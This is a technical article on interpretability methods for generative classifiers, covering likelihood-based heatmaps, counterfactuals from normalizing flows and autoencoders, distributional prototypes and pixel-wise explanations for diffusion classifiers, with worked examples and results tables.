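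The 2019 workshop paper acknowledges that the order matters and suggests training the likelihood model on random orders to reduce the effect. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues did this for handwritten digits, with a flow that processed blocks of 7 by 7 pixels in random order. Such training lets a model evaluate any order, and it may prevent one order from being modelled better than another. But it can't remove the dependence, which appears in the table even though those numbers come from exact probabilities. Averaging over all orders would remove it, which is the idea behind Shapley values. This takes a lot of computation, though, since even ten features have about 3.6 million orders.

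Text at least has a natural order. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (Rahaman, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the earlier tokens and the class. It chooses the class with the lowest total prediction error, so it already computes the terms needed for a word-by-word explanation. The paper uses them only to classify, because it studies how well such models work after compression. Colouring each word by its term would be easy, but research on generative text classifiers has mostly been about accuracy and robustness.

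Anyone who tries this should check how the model treats the start of the text. Rahaman and colleagues' formula begins with the second token, so unless a start marker fills the first position, the opening word gets no term and only influences the words after it. In an email beginning "Prize claim", neither word would add to the score, because "prize" isn't scored and "claim" is predictable after it. The explanation would be faithful, since the classifier also ignores this evidence, but a reader would probably think something had gone wrong.

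### Scoring the tokens of an image

In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao apply a similar decomposition to images. Their model predicts an image's 680 tokens grid by grid, from coarse to fine, with only 55 tokens in the five coarsest grids. It predicts all the tokens in a grid at once from the class and the coarser grids. It therefore uses the chain rule across grids and, like naive Bayes, treats the tokens within each grid as conditionally independent.

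They score each token r by its token-wise mutual information with the class y:

log [p(r | coarser grids, y) / p(r | coarser grids)]

The name "pointwise mutual information" comes from linguistics, where it refers to a measure of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. A positive score means the class makes the token more likely. Computing the score takes two passes through the network, one with the class and one without it.

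By the rules of probability, p(r | coarser grids) is an average over all the classes, weighted by each class's probability given the coarser grids. Computing it exactly would take one pass per class. A single pass without a class gives the network's own estimate, which may differ from that average, so the scores for one class may not add up to the change from its log prior to its log posterior.

Subtracting the scores for a rival class solves this because the uncertain denominator cancels. This leaves each token's log likelihood ratio between the two classes, and the ratios for all 680 tokens sum exactly to the log likelihood ratio of the image. As with the IB-INN heatmaps, the map that compares two classes is better justified than the map for one class.

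The main example is a photograph of a little blue heron. One map shows which regions the model associates with "little blue heron", and another does the same for "goose", the highest-ranked wrong class. The difference between the two maps shows which regions favour "little blue heron" over "goose". In a photograph of a green mamba, the map highlights the snake's head and not the green leaf behind it. If the model had relied on the background, the map would presumably have highlighted the leaf.

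The mistakes are perhaps more useful. One photograph labelled "modem" also shows a laptop, and the model predicts "laptop". The map for each label highlights the matching object, which suggests that the model detected both and that the image needed two labels. In other cases, such as hens and cocks, the prediction is wrong even though the maps highlight sensible regions for both classes, so a map can show where the evidence is without showing whether the model weighed it correctly.

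These are selected examples, though Chen and colleagues also compare the maps with LIME and SHAP numerically, with better results after fine-tuning than before.

#### How the order of the grids affects the maps

The coarse grids always come first, so they get the credit for any evidence they share with the finer grids. If they already reveal the outline of a heron, the finer tokens that are predictable from this outline will get little credit. A faint patch over the bird's neck in the fine grids could mean that the neck doesn't matter or that the coarse tokens had already accounted for it. The model can't process the grids in another order, so we can't average over orders to check.

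Within a grid, the problem is the reverse. Two neighbouring tokens that both depict the beak each get full credit, even if one would be enough to predict the other. This is the same double counting as with "claim your prize". It is faithful to the model, which multiplies the two probabilities, but it can exaggerate the importance of large, uniform regions.

The formula also doesn't specify how to turn the scores into a picture. The area a token covers ranges from much of the image in the coarsest grids to a small square in the finest. Spreading a coarse token's score evenly over its area would preserve the sum but blur evidence that may have come from one small part of it.

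### Where the map and the decision differ

The scores decompose the likelihood of one sequence of tokens. The best version of the classifier, A-VARC+, uses a more complicated decision rule, so the maps do not fully explain its decisions.

One difference comes from pruning, which leaves only ten classes after the six coarsest grids, which contain 91 of the 680 tokens. If "goose" is pruned at this stage, the classifier rejects it without using the other 589 tokens. A contrastive map over all the tokens would still show those 589 as evidence against "goose". A faithful map for a pruned class would stop at the sixth grid.

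The other difference comes from likelihood smoothing. For the last three candidates, the classifier adds up the likelihoods from three slightly noisy copies of the image's features. A sum of products doesn't split into one term per token. It can also reverse the decision, as an example with two copies shows (the likelihoods are in arbitrary units):

| | Likelihood under "heron" | Likelihood under "goose" |
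|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Copy 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Sum | 9 | 11 |

A map made from copy 1 would explain odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "heron", but the classifier chooses "goose". Adding the log-likelihoods of the copies instead would keep the explanation additive, because each copy's log ratio still splits over its tokens. This could change the prediction, but here the classifier would still choose "goose", because the product of the likelihoods is 18 for "goose" and 8 for "heron".

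Chen and colleagues used smoothing because barely visible noise changed 69% of the tokens in one example, which is also a reason to be cautious about the maps. They added this noise to the output of the encoder, the network that prepares the image for conversion into tokens, not to the pixels. The likelihoods also changed noticeably.

Different tokens can stand for nearly the same patch of image, and the replacements may favour the heron about as strongly as the originals did, so 69% of the map isn't necessarily arbitrary. But each score belongs to a particular token, so most of the scores behind the map would have to be recomputed for an image that looks the same to a person. The accuracy gained from smoothing also means that the evidence from a single set of tokens is often unreliable enough to change the prediction.

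Chen and colleagues do not measure how much the contrastive maps change across noisy copies of the same image. A simple test would be to draw the map for several copies and see whether the same regions stay bright. The maps may well be steadier after fine-tuning, since smoothing then improves accuracy by only about one percentage point instead of five. Until someone runs this test, it would be sensible to average the maps over several copies and ignore details that appear in only one.

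## Counterfactual images and prototypes made by running the model in reverse

A counterfactual image can show what a bird's neck would have to look like for the model to predict "goose" instead of "heron", whereas a heatmap can only mark the neck as evidence for "heron". Most discriminative networks discard too much of the input to produce such an image on their own. A normalizing flow can turn any latent code back into an image, so editing the code is enough to produce a counterfactual. Running the flow in reverse can also turn a class mean, or a random sample from a class's Gaussian, into an image of how the model represents that class.

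### Moving a code from one class to another

In *ECINN*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) described a simple way to edit the code. ECINN (efficient counterfactuals from invertible neural networks) starts from a trained IB-INN. It runs the training images through the network once, groups them by predicted class, and averages the codes in each group. Let Δ be the average code of the target class q minus the average code of the predicted class p. The counterfactual is then

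x̂ = f⁻¹(f(x) + α Δ)

Backgrounds and orientations vary within a class, so they should cancel out in the average, leaving only what is typical of the class. Adding Δ should therefore change the class and little else. Each counterfactual takes one forward pass and one reverse pass, while one competing method by default allows up to a thousand classifier evaluations.

The number α sets the size of the change. Hvilshøj and colleagues make two counterfactuals for each image. The "tipping-point" counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, at the smallest change in this direction that makes the two classes equally probable. The "convincing" one lies well inside the target class. Both are useful because an image halfway between a cat and a dog may have ears typical of neither animal.

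To find the tipping point, let w = μ_q − μ_p and b = −½ (μ_p + μ_q) · w. With equal priors, w · z + b is the log odds of q against p for a code z. These must be zero after the edit:

w · (z + α₀ Δ) + b = 0

α₀ = −(w · z + b) / (w · Δ)

If the average codes match the class means, Δ equals w. In that case α₀ is the code's distance from the boundary divided by the distance between the two means, so a typical image has an α₀ of about 0.5. For the convincing counterfactual, the paper uses the rule of thumb α₁ = 4/5 + α₀/2.

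Suppose the class means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and an image from the first class has the code (−0.5, 1). Then w = Δ = (2, 0), b = 0, and the log odds are −1, which gives α₀ = 0.25. Adding 0.25Δ moves the code to (0, 1), which is on the boundary. The rule of thumb gives α₁ = 0.925, which moves the code to (1.35, 1), where the second class has a posterior of 0.94. The vertical coordinate stays at 1. It doesn't affect the class, and it may hold features such as the slant of a digit, which the counterfactual should keep.

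The rule of thumb works less well for images that the model classifies very confidently. When Δ = w, the log odds at α₁ are ‖w‖² (4/5 − α₀/2), so a larger α₀ makes the counterfactual less convincing. If α₀ is above 1.6, the edit doesn't reach the boundary. The rule also works less well for similar classes. The means of the tabby and tiger cats are 1.68 units apart, so the counterfactual of a typical image would have a posterior of only 0.83.

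A third class can also interfere, because the formula for α₀ uses only p and q. If the example had another class with its mean at (0.5, 2), the tipping point at (0, 1) would be closer to that mean than to either of the others, so the model would assign the tipping-point image to the third class. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that their convincing counterfactuals are not guaranteed to reach the target class, but found that they did in practice.

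### Dots, digits and faces

Hvilshøj and colleagues first tested ECINN on FakeMNIST, a dataset built so that the correct explanation is known. They gave each MNIST digit a new random label from 0 to 9 and marked the label by whitening one of ten pixels in the top left corner, so only those ten pixels (1.3% of the image) contain information about the class. The counterfactuals moved the white dot to the correct new position and left the digit unchanged.

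At the tipping point, the dot almost disappeared, which makes sense for an image equally likely to come from either class. But every training image has a dot, so the result is unlike any of them. Tipping-point images can therefore look unrealistic even when the method works perfectly.

On ordinary MNIST, ECINN turned a 3 into each of the other nine digits. Many of the tipping-point images could pass for either digit. The edits kept the handwriting style, so a narrow, tilted 1 became a narrow, tilted 0, and bold 4s became bold 9s.

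The third dataset, CelebA-HQ, contains photographs of celebrities' faces. Hvilshøj and colleagues trained separate models to detect smiling, high cheekbones, lipstick and heavy makeup. The smile model could make frowning people smile without visibly changing their hair, skin colour or background. However, some of the convincing counterfactuals looked unrealistic, particularly when a mouth had to open or close, and a few had small artifacts at the edge of the image. The researchers expect that enlarging the models from about 40 million to 200 million parameters would fix this, but they lacked the resources to try.

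The most interesting counterfactuals came from the lipstick model. They changed the whole face instead of just the lips, and the changes closely matched those of the makeup model. Hvilshøj and colleagues conclude that the lipstick model had learned to detect makeup in general. This is plausible, since people who wear lipstick often wear other makeup too, and it is the kind of shortcut an explanation should reveal.

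But this conclusion depends on Δ pointing in nearly the same direction as w. The classifier uses only w to choose between two classes, whereas Δ contains every average difference between the two groups of codes. If the codes don't follow the Gaussians well, Δ can include differences that the classifier ignores, and the counterfactual could show eye makeup changing even if the prediction depended only on the lips. Repeating the edit with the model's own class means would remove this doubt. A more direct test would be to change only the lips in a photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

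These experiments all used a rescaled β of 1 or 1.4, because higher values improve accuracy but make the counterfactuals worse. The method therefore works best on the models with better densities. It may be hard to extend to more varied images. Carmichael and colleagues report that Peters interpolated between codes in an IB-INN and got images too noisy to interpret.

### Measuring the quality of a counterfactual

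Judging counterfactuals by eye is unreliable, but the obvious measurements can be misleading too. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) compared ECINN with two methods that change an image by gradient descent until an ordinary convolutional network assigns it to another class. These were the results for the makeup label on CelebA-HQ:

| Method | Changes the predicted class | Distance from the input | FID | Second classifier agrees |
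|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pixels | 96.1% | 147 | 206 | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent with an autoencoder | 81.1% | 344 | 484 | 32.8% |
| ECINN | 99.3% | 684 | 98 | 89.9% |

The distance adds up the changes to the pixels, so a smaller value should mean a more minimal edit. Gradient descent on pixels gets by far the smallest distances, but only because it makes tiny changes that alter the network's prediction without looking like makeup. A person can learn very little from these adversarial examples.

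The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures realism by comparing the features that a neural network extracts from real and generated images, and lower scores are better. ECINN had the best FID on faces, but on MNIST gradient descent on pixels scored better (50 against 91), although its images looked worse. FID compares whole collections of images, so a generator that ignored its input and produced random realistic faces could still score well.

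Other measures fail in stranger ways. IM2, for example, compares how two autoencoders reconstruct the counterfactual, and a low score is supposed to mean that the image is easy to interpret. But an almost completely black image scored better than a recognizable 8, presumably because a blank image is easier to reconstruct.

Hvilshøj and colleagues propose two measures that rely on additional classifiers. The oracle score, in the last column of the table, is the share of counterfactuals to which a second, independently trained classifier assigns the same class as the first. Tiny adversarial changes tend to alter only one network's prediction, so they should score badly. But the score depends heavily on the second classifier. Retraining that classifier with pixel values in [0, 1] instead of [−0.5, 0.5] lowered the score for the same gradient-descent images on MNIST from 73% to 48%.

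The other proposed measure, the label variation score, needs a dataset with several labels per image. It trains a separate classifier for each label and measures how much each classifier's output changes between the original image and the counterfactual. On FakeMNIST, ECINN's counterfactuals strongly changed the output of the dot classifier and didn't change the output of the digit classifier at all. When ECINN added or removed makeup, the predictions for "lipstick" and "attractive" changed more than those for "smiling" and "high cheekbones".

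In this comparison, ECINN explained an invertible network, while the other two methods explained a convolutional one. Hvilshøj and colleagues point out that some of the differences may therefore come from the networks instead of the methods.

A more basic problem is that agreement with a second classifier doesn't measure faithfulness. Suppose a classifier had learned to recognize ships by a photographer's watermark. A faithful counterfactual would remove the watermark and leave the ship, but a second classifier without this flaw would still label the image "ship", so the counterfactual would get a low oracle score. High scores are still useful because they show that the images resemble the target class.

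#### A test with people

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked whether counterfactuals from an invertible network help people discover what a classifier relies on. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal that are made of blocks and differ in leg position, and they made colour and block shape correlate with the class. The classifier was a linear layer on top of a flow, so they could make counterfactuals much like ECINN's by moving an image's features along the layer's weight vector and then inverting the flow.

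The study had 240 participants, and the researchers analysed the answers of 192. Each participant saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The baseline was a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Counterfactuals | Sorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | 100.0% | 85.9% |
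| Colour | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour, the two most influential attributes. They were worse for the background, which the researchers counted as irrelevant, because the edits slightly changed its colour. The change was only 0.045, compared with 0.66 for the legs on the same scale, but 21 participants noticed it, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

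Those 12 were partly right, because changing the background alone reversed 2.6% of the model's predictions, not much less than the 3.9% for block shape. But only the shape pushed predictions in a fairly consistent direction. Still, when a method changes several things at once, people have to guess which changes matter, and a sorted grid of real images is much easier to produce.

### Counterfactuals from an approximate inverse

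A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that turns codes back into images. The decoder only approximately reverses the encoder, so the network is easier to design than a flow but lacks a flow's guarantee of exact inversion. In *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024) built a classifier of this type. Each class has a Gaussian in the space of codes, whose mean serves as the class prototype. The model classifies a code by applying Bayes' rule to these Gaussians, so the classifier needs no parameters of its own.

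GdVAE's encoder takes the class as an input, but the class of a new image is unknown. The model therefore starts with the overall class frequencies as its estimate, encodes the image, classifies the codes to improve the estimate, and repeats the encoding and classification with the new estimate.

To make a counterfactual, the user chooses the probability that the target class should have. Let δ be the corresponding log odds. If the classes share the same variances Σ, the log odds are again w · z + b, now with w = Σ⁻¹(μ_q − μ_p). Moving the code in a direction v gives the requested value when

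z′ = z + κ v,  with κ = (δ − w · z − b) / (w · v)

Haselhoff and colleagues derive two "local" directions, which minimize the change to the code. The direction is w for ordinary distance and Σw, which equals μ_q − μ_p, for a distance that measures each coordinate in standard deviations. ECINN estimates the second direction from average codes. The two directions are identical when all the variances are one, as in the IB-INN.

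In the earlier example, a user who wants a posterior of 0.90 for the second class needs δ = 2.20. This gives κ = 0.80 and moves the code from (−0.5, 1) to (1.10, 1). The same formula would work in a flow, so ECINN doesn't really need its rule of thumb for α₁.

GdVAE also makes "global" counterfactuals, which move the code straight towards the prototype of the target class. In the example, the same request of 0.90 gives (1.10, −0.07). The vertical coordinate is now close to zero, and what was individual about the image is nearly gone too. Global counterfactuals from different images look similar, so readers can learn more from them about the target class than about the original image.

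#### The cost of an approximate decoder

The formula guarantees the posterior of the edited code. But if someone decodes this code and gives the resulting image back to the model, the encoder may produce a different code. Haselhoff and colleagues add a consistency loss in training to reduce this mismatch, then test how much of it remains. They requested probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 and compared them with the model's actual output for each decoded image. Taking the square root of their mean squared errors gives the typical error in probability:

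| Method | Typical error, MNIST | Typical error, faces | FID, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GdVAE, local (Σw) | 0.09 | 0.19 | 85.6 |
| GdVAE, global | 0.07 | 0.14 | 128.9 |
| ECINN's direction | 0.13 | 0.24 | 95.4 |
| EBPE (separately trained generator) | 0.07 | 0.11 | 191.7 |

An error of 0.19 is large enough that a user who asks for a face with a 70% predicted probability of smiling could easily get one with a probability of 50% or 90%. With a flow, the error would be zero apart from rounding and any clipping of pixel values, because encoding the counterfactual returns exactly the edited code.

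The ECINN row doesn't test this advantage because Haselhoff and colleagues applied ECINN's way of finding a direction to GdVAE's own autoencoder, whose decoder is approximate. ECINN's results on faces also varied a lot between training runs, so its disadvantage there is uncertain.

No method was best on every measure. The two that matched the requested probability most closely on faces also produced the least realistic images in the table. On MNIST, where the task was to turn 0s into 1s and 1s into 0s, realism scores suffered because there are no real digits halfway between 0 and 1. The same problem arose with FakeMNIST's missing dot.

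On digits and faces, GdVAE was about as accurate as a similar network with an ordinary classifier, but it was less accurate on CIFAR-10, at 65.1% compared with 69.0%. These networks were deliberately small. Haselhoff and colleagues also placed their classifier inside a pretrained StyleGAN, an image generator, and produced convincing smiles in face images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The flows in the ECINN experiments worked at much lower resolutions.

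The decoded prototypes can also reveal something about the training data. In the smile classifier, they looked female, which suggested that the model might work less well for men. Its accuracy was 89.9% for men and 91.1% for women, but accuracy for men varied by about 1.4 points between training runs, so the gap is only weak confirmation.

#### Galaxies with missing spirals

*Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (Cao, Krieger and colleagues, 2024) combines the two designs. An encoder compresses a picture of a galaxy into a code with two parts, one for class information and one for everything else. An invertible flow then maps the first part to a point in a space with a Gaussian for each class, and the model chooses the class with the nearest mean. To make a counterfactual, the model moves this point across the class boundary, runs the flow backwards, and decodes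 the result together with the unchanged second part.

The dataset contained 17,736 telescope images of galaxies in ten classes. The model was about 80% accurate overall but only 41% accurate for disturbed galaxies, which have no typical shape. Many of the counterfactuals made sense. For example, a round galaxy became longer when the target class was "cigar-shaped", and edge-on galaxies gained or lost a central bulge.

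However, the counterfactuals for different types of spiral galaxy all looked much the same. Cao and colleagues explain that the encoder removes fine details such as spiral arms before the code reaches the flow. Although the flow is exactly invertible, it can't restore details missing from the code. The similar counterfactuals therefore reflect a real limitation of the classifier, which also has to distinguish the spirals without those details.

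Their images also look more detailed than the decoder's output. They take the difference between the decoded counterfactual and the decoded original, then add it to the real photograph:

displayed image = x + (decoded counterfactual − decoded original)

This keeps all the detail that the decoder lost and is a sensible way to show what changed. But it makes the counterfactual look more realistic than the model could have made it, and the classifier's output for the combined image could differ from its output for the edited code. Cao and colleagues report a similarity of 0.96 between originals and counterfactuals, where 1 means identical, but the nearly unchanged spirals would help raise this score.

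### Prototypes that are distributions

A prototype explains a prediction by comparison, as in "this is a bird because it looks like that bird". In most prototype networks, each prototype is a single point in latent space, which people usually visualise with the nearest training image. Carmichael and colleagues argue that one point isn't very informative. If the prototype is a picture of a blue jay, a person can't tell whether the model relies on the bird's colour, shape or feather texture. A range of examples would help, because whatever they have in common is more likely to matter.

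Their model, ProtoFlow, therefore represents each class by a mixture of K Gaussians, each of which is a prototype:

p(z|y) = Σ_k π_{y,k} N(z; μ_{y,k}, Σ_{y,k})

The weights π measure how much each prototype contributes to its class. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior as usual. To see a prototype, a user can draw several codes from its Gaussian and run the flow backwards to turn them into images.

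ProtoFlow reaches 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Carmichael and colleagues list 84.6% for ProtoVAE, a prototype network based on a variational autoencoder. ProtoFlow's advantage may come from its large pretrained network rather than its prototypes. When Haselhoff and colleagues trained ProtoVAE with their own smaller network, its accuracy was only 76.6%. That is 8 points below the listed figure, a larger difference than the 6.9 points between ProtoFlow and ProtoVAE.

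#### How many prototypes the model needs

Carmichael and colleagues removed the prototypes with the lowest weights, using an automatic threshold, and measured the accuracy again:

| Dataset | Prototypes removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.0% | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.9% | 69.8% | 69.6% |

Removing prototypes makes the explanation shorter, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. But the model had ten prototypes for each of the 100 classes, so removing 89.9% of them left only about one per class. On that dataset, ProtoFlow was therefore not much different from a flow with a single Gaussian per class, and it made little use of its ability to represent several kinds of apple or bus. MNIST was the exception, with accuracy falling by three points and the storage needed per pixel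 doubling, so at least some of the low-weight prototypes there were useful.

#### Clear means with noisy samples

The most surprising result came from comparing two versions of ProtoFlow, trained on CIFAR-10 with and without a consistency loss. This loss encourages the model to give the same prediction for two altered copies of an image, and is unrelated to GdVAE's loss of the same name.

| Training | Image of the prototype's mean | Images of random samples |
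|---|---|---|
| With consistency loss | Fairly clear | Mostly noise |
| Without consistency loss | Blurry and uninformative | Good, varied examples of the class |

The first model looks more interpretable to someone who sees only the means, but the second does to someone who sees only the samples. Carmichael and colleagues regard this as evidence against single-point prototypes, since the mean can look clear even when the rest of the distribution is meaningless.

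They also found that the codes of real images were clearly farther from the nearest prototype mean in the model with the consistency loss. Its prototypes may therefore cover regions where few real codes fall, which would explain the noise. The mean is an unusual point in either model, because almost no codes lie near the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian.

To get better pictures from the model with the consistency loss, Carmichael and colleagues sample only from the region close to each mean. Image generators often do this, but it is questionable in an explanation. If each coordinate is limited to one standard deviation, the samples lie only about 54% as far from the mean as ordinary samples. The pictures then show the best-looking part of the prototype, where few of the model's real inputs are likely to be.

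#### How directly the prototypes explain a decision

ProtoFlow's reported predictions are harder to explain than its formula suggests. The underlying flow adds random noise to the code as it processes an image, so the same image gets a slightly different code each time. Carmichael and colleagues' reported results average over 100 random samples and five altered versions of each image, so a statement that "the code is most likely under this prototype" describes only one of these passes. The most likely prototype is fairly stable, though. Adding noise to the images left it unchanged in 88% to more than 99% of cases, depending on the dataset.

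ProtoFlow can also produce heatmaps that show which parts of an image match a prototype, such as a bird's beak or a car's bumper. It pastes one small patch at a time into the average of all the training images and calculates the likelihood of the resulting image under the prototype. The classifier never processes these composite images when making ordinary predictions, and the method assumes that patches are independent. Carmichael and colleagues describe it as an "approximate, post hoc method". It essentially reverses the patch-covering approach to saliency maps, and it would work with any model that gives a score for the prototype.

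### Whether an edit added after training counts as built in

Haselhoff and colleagues classify ECINN as post hoc because it must analyse the training data to find the direction Δ. They also object that ECINN only approximates the classifier's decision function. This objection holds for the direction but not for the tipping point, because the formula for α₀ uses the actual class means and puts the code exactly on the boundary between the two classes.

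The data analysis is also easy to avoid. Using μ_q − μ_p instead of Δ gives a counterfactual that depends only on the trained model, and GdVAE's formula replaces the rule of thumb for α₁ with a probability that the user chooses. This version requires no learning or estimation after training, so it seems fair to call it built in.

Someone still has to choose the direction of the edit, because adding any movement at right angles to w leaves the log odds unchanged. Infinitely many edits therefore reach the same posterior, and taking the shortest one is only a convention. The counterfactual illustrates the decision rule, but the classifier doesn't compute it when classifying an image.

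These images are possible mainly because the model is invertible. Zhuang and colleagues made similar ones with an invertible network that had never learned a density. Learning a density seems to make the images more realistic, which would explain why ECINN's counterfactuals get worse as β rises.

A model can also learn to produce counterfactuals during training. In *HyConEx*, Marszalek, Movsum-zada and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier for tabular data, such as loan applications, that generates a separate linear classifier for every input. Each row of the linear classifier's weights scores one class, and subtracting that row from the input gives a counterfactual for the class. The training loss penalizes counterfactuals that miss their target class, move too far from the input, or have low density under a separate normalizing flow.

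These counterfactuals are more fully built in than ECINN's because the model produces them with the prediction, leaving nothing to choose afterwards. But they are less certain to reach their target than counterfactuals from a flow with two classes, where the arithmetic guarantees success. Here, the model generates a new linear classifier for the counterfactual, which may disagree with the original one, so only training makes the counterfactual likely to reach its target.

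Recent post-hoc methods have made the practical advantage of built-in counterfactuals fairly small. *LeapFactual*, mostly by the same researchers as the galaxy study, runs an image's autoencoder code back towards random noise under its original class and then forward again under the target class. It may have to repeat this several times, checking the classifier's prediction each time. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one network to transform images directly from any class into any other, with the classifier's output as part of the loss. On CIFAR-10, all of its counterfactuals reached the target class, and the classifier it explained was more accurate (94.8%) than either ProtoFlow or the IB-INN.

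CounterFlow changes the image gradually. In most of the examples that Sevellec and colleagues show, the prediction switches early, and the later changes make the image look more like the target class. Someone who sees only the final image therefore can't tell which changes were needed to switch the prediction and which ones the generator added for realism. ECINN's tipping-point images help with this, and CounterFlow could offer something similar by also showing the image at the moment the prediction switches.

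## Explanations from diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models classify more accurately than flows but provide less material for explanations. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, usually with a label or text description as an extra input. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same network can classify images without further training, because it predicts the noise more accurately when given the correct label.

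### Choosing the label that best predicts the noise

The classifier first mixes the image x with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The timestep t runs from 1 to 1,000. As it increases, ᾱ_t falls from nearly one to nearly zero and the image fades. The network takes the noisy image and a candidate label y, and returns an estimate ε̂(x_t, y) of the noise. The true noise is known, so the squared error is easy to compute. The classifier repeats this for many timesteps and noise samples, then chooses the label with the smallest average error:

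E(y) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, y)‖²

Every label has to be tested with the same noise samples. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog that resembles a Samoyed. The error varied greatly between noise samples, but the difference between the two breeds' errors varied much less.

Diffusion classifiers use the average error in place of the likelihood p(x|y), which is too hard to compute. A lower bound on log p(x|y) is roughly a constant minus a weighted sum of the errors at all timesteps. Li and colleagues drop the weights, which raises ImageNet accuracy from 71.6% to 77.5% for images 256 pixels wide, even though the weighted sum is better justified as an estimate of the likelihood.

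They also replace the sum over timesteps with an average, which changes the confidence but not the prediction. If the average errors of two labels differ by 0.01, their formula gives the better label a posterior of 0.5025. Summing over 1,000 timesteps would make the difference 10 and the posterior 0.99995. A posterior from this formula is hard to interpret without knowing how well it is calibrated.

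### What a flow has that a diffusion model lacks

There is an exact link between noise and likelihood, but it requires a perfect denoiser. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, write it as

−log p(x|y) = ½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_α, y)‖² dα + constant

where α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio and E averages over the noise. Real networks are imperfect and the integral has to be sampled, so the likelihood ratios that Kong and colleagues compute could be too high or too low. A flow gives its own likelihood exactly in one pass.

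A diffusion model also has no class means, because it takes the label as an input instead of comparing one latent code with every class. Kong and colleagues used diffusion models as continuous normalizing flows to map images to latent codes, and they almost always recovered the original image closely from its code. But the mapping depends on the text prompt, so an image has a different code for every label. All the labels share the same Gaussian, which leaves no distances between classes to plot.

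### Splitting the score over the image

The squared error is a sum over pixels, which makes one kind of explanation very easy. For labels a and b, the share of pixel j is

D_j = average over t and ε of [(ε − ε̂(x_t, b))_j² − (ε − ε̂(x_t, a))_j²]

This is positive where label a predicts the noise better. The shares add up exactly to E(b) − E(a), the difference that decides between the two labels. Here is an example with three pixels and one noise sample:

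| Pixel | True noise | Estimate, "heron" | Estimate, "goose" | Error, "heron" | Error, "goose" | Share for "heron" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.36 | +0.32 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.00 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Total | | | | 0.08 | 0.37 | +0.29 |

The IB-INN's posterior heatmap has a shared denominator to divide up, but this map does not. It also doesn't depend on the order of the features, unlike the chain rule.

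The map shows where the label improved the noise estimate. The evidence the network used may be elsewhere, because it estimates the noise at each pixel from the whole noisy image. For example, if a clearly visible beak already identifies the bird as a heron, the label may do little to improve the estimate at the neck.

Kong and colleagues come close to using this map. They measure how much information a word in a caption gives the model about each part of an image. Their first measure is the reduction in squared error when the model receives the word, which is the same kind of difference as D_j. Their second, which they generally prefer because it is less noisy, is the squared difference between the two noise estimates. This measure can't be negative, so it can't show evidence against a label. In the example above, it would give 0.16, 0.01 and 0.04, and pixel 3 would appear to support "heron"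 although it favours "goose".

They tested the second kind of map by using it to outline objects. Its overlap with the true outlines was 34%, slightly below the 35% for maps of the network's attention, and combining the two gave 43%. They also removed words from captions and regenerated the images. Their measure predicted how much each image changed much better than attention did. For example, removing "bed" from the caption for an image of a woman in a hospital changed almost nothing, and the measure for "bed" was low even though the attention map highlighted the bed.

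This is good evidence that the measure describes how words affect generation, but it doesn't test an explanation of a classifier's choice. *DiffusionPID* (2024) also computes likelihood ratios for each pixel, again to study how a prompt's words influence a generated image.

#### Why one label's errors are not enough

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) use error heatmaps to study classification in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, though their maps are not the exact split. To make each map, they denoise the image in a single step under one caption, decode the result to pixels, and subtract the original image. They find that the errors are concentrated in the background and conclude that large backgrounds dominate the decision.

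Error heatmaps alone don't show which regions decided the prediction, because errors that are the same under both labels cancel. Suppose the background contributes an error of 50 under either label, while the bird contributes 3 under "heron" and 4 under "goose". More than 90% of the error is in the background, but only the bird affects the prediction.

Their experiments with altered backgrounds are more convincing. They compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to captions, on 20 ImageNet classes:

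| Classifier | Original | Background with altered colour | Background with altered texture | No background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 91.4% | 76.8% | 72.4% | 81.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 97.5% | 92.0% | 90.1% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier lost 15 to 19 points when the background changed, so the background affects its decisions. Showing where the background had this effect in a single image would require a difference map. For OpenCLIP, Fathi and colleagues report a loss of about 2 points in their summary but 5.5 and 7.4 points in their table.

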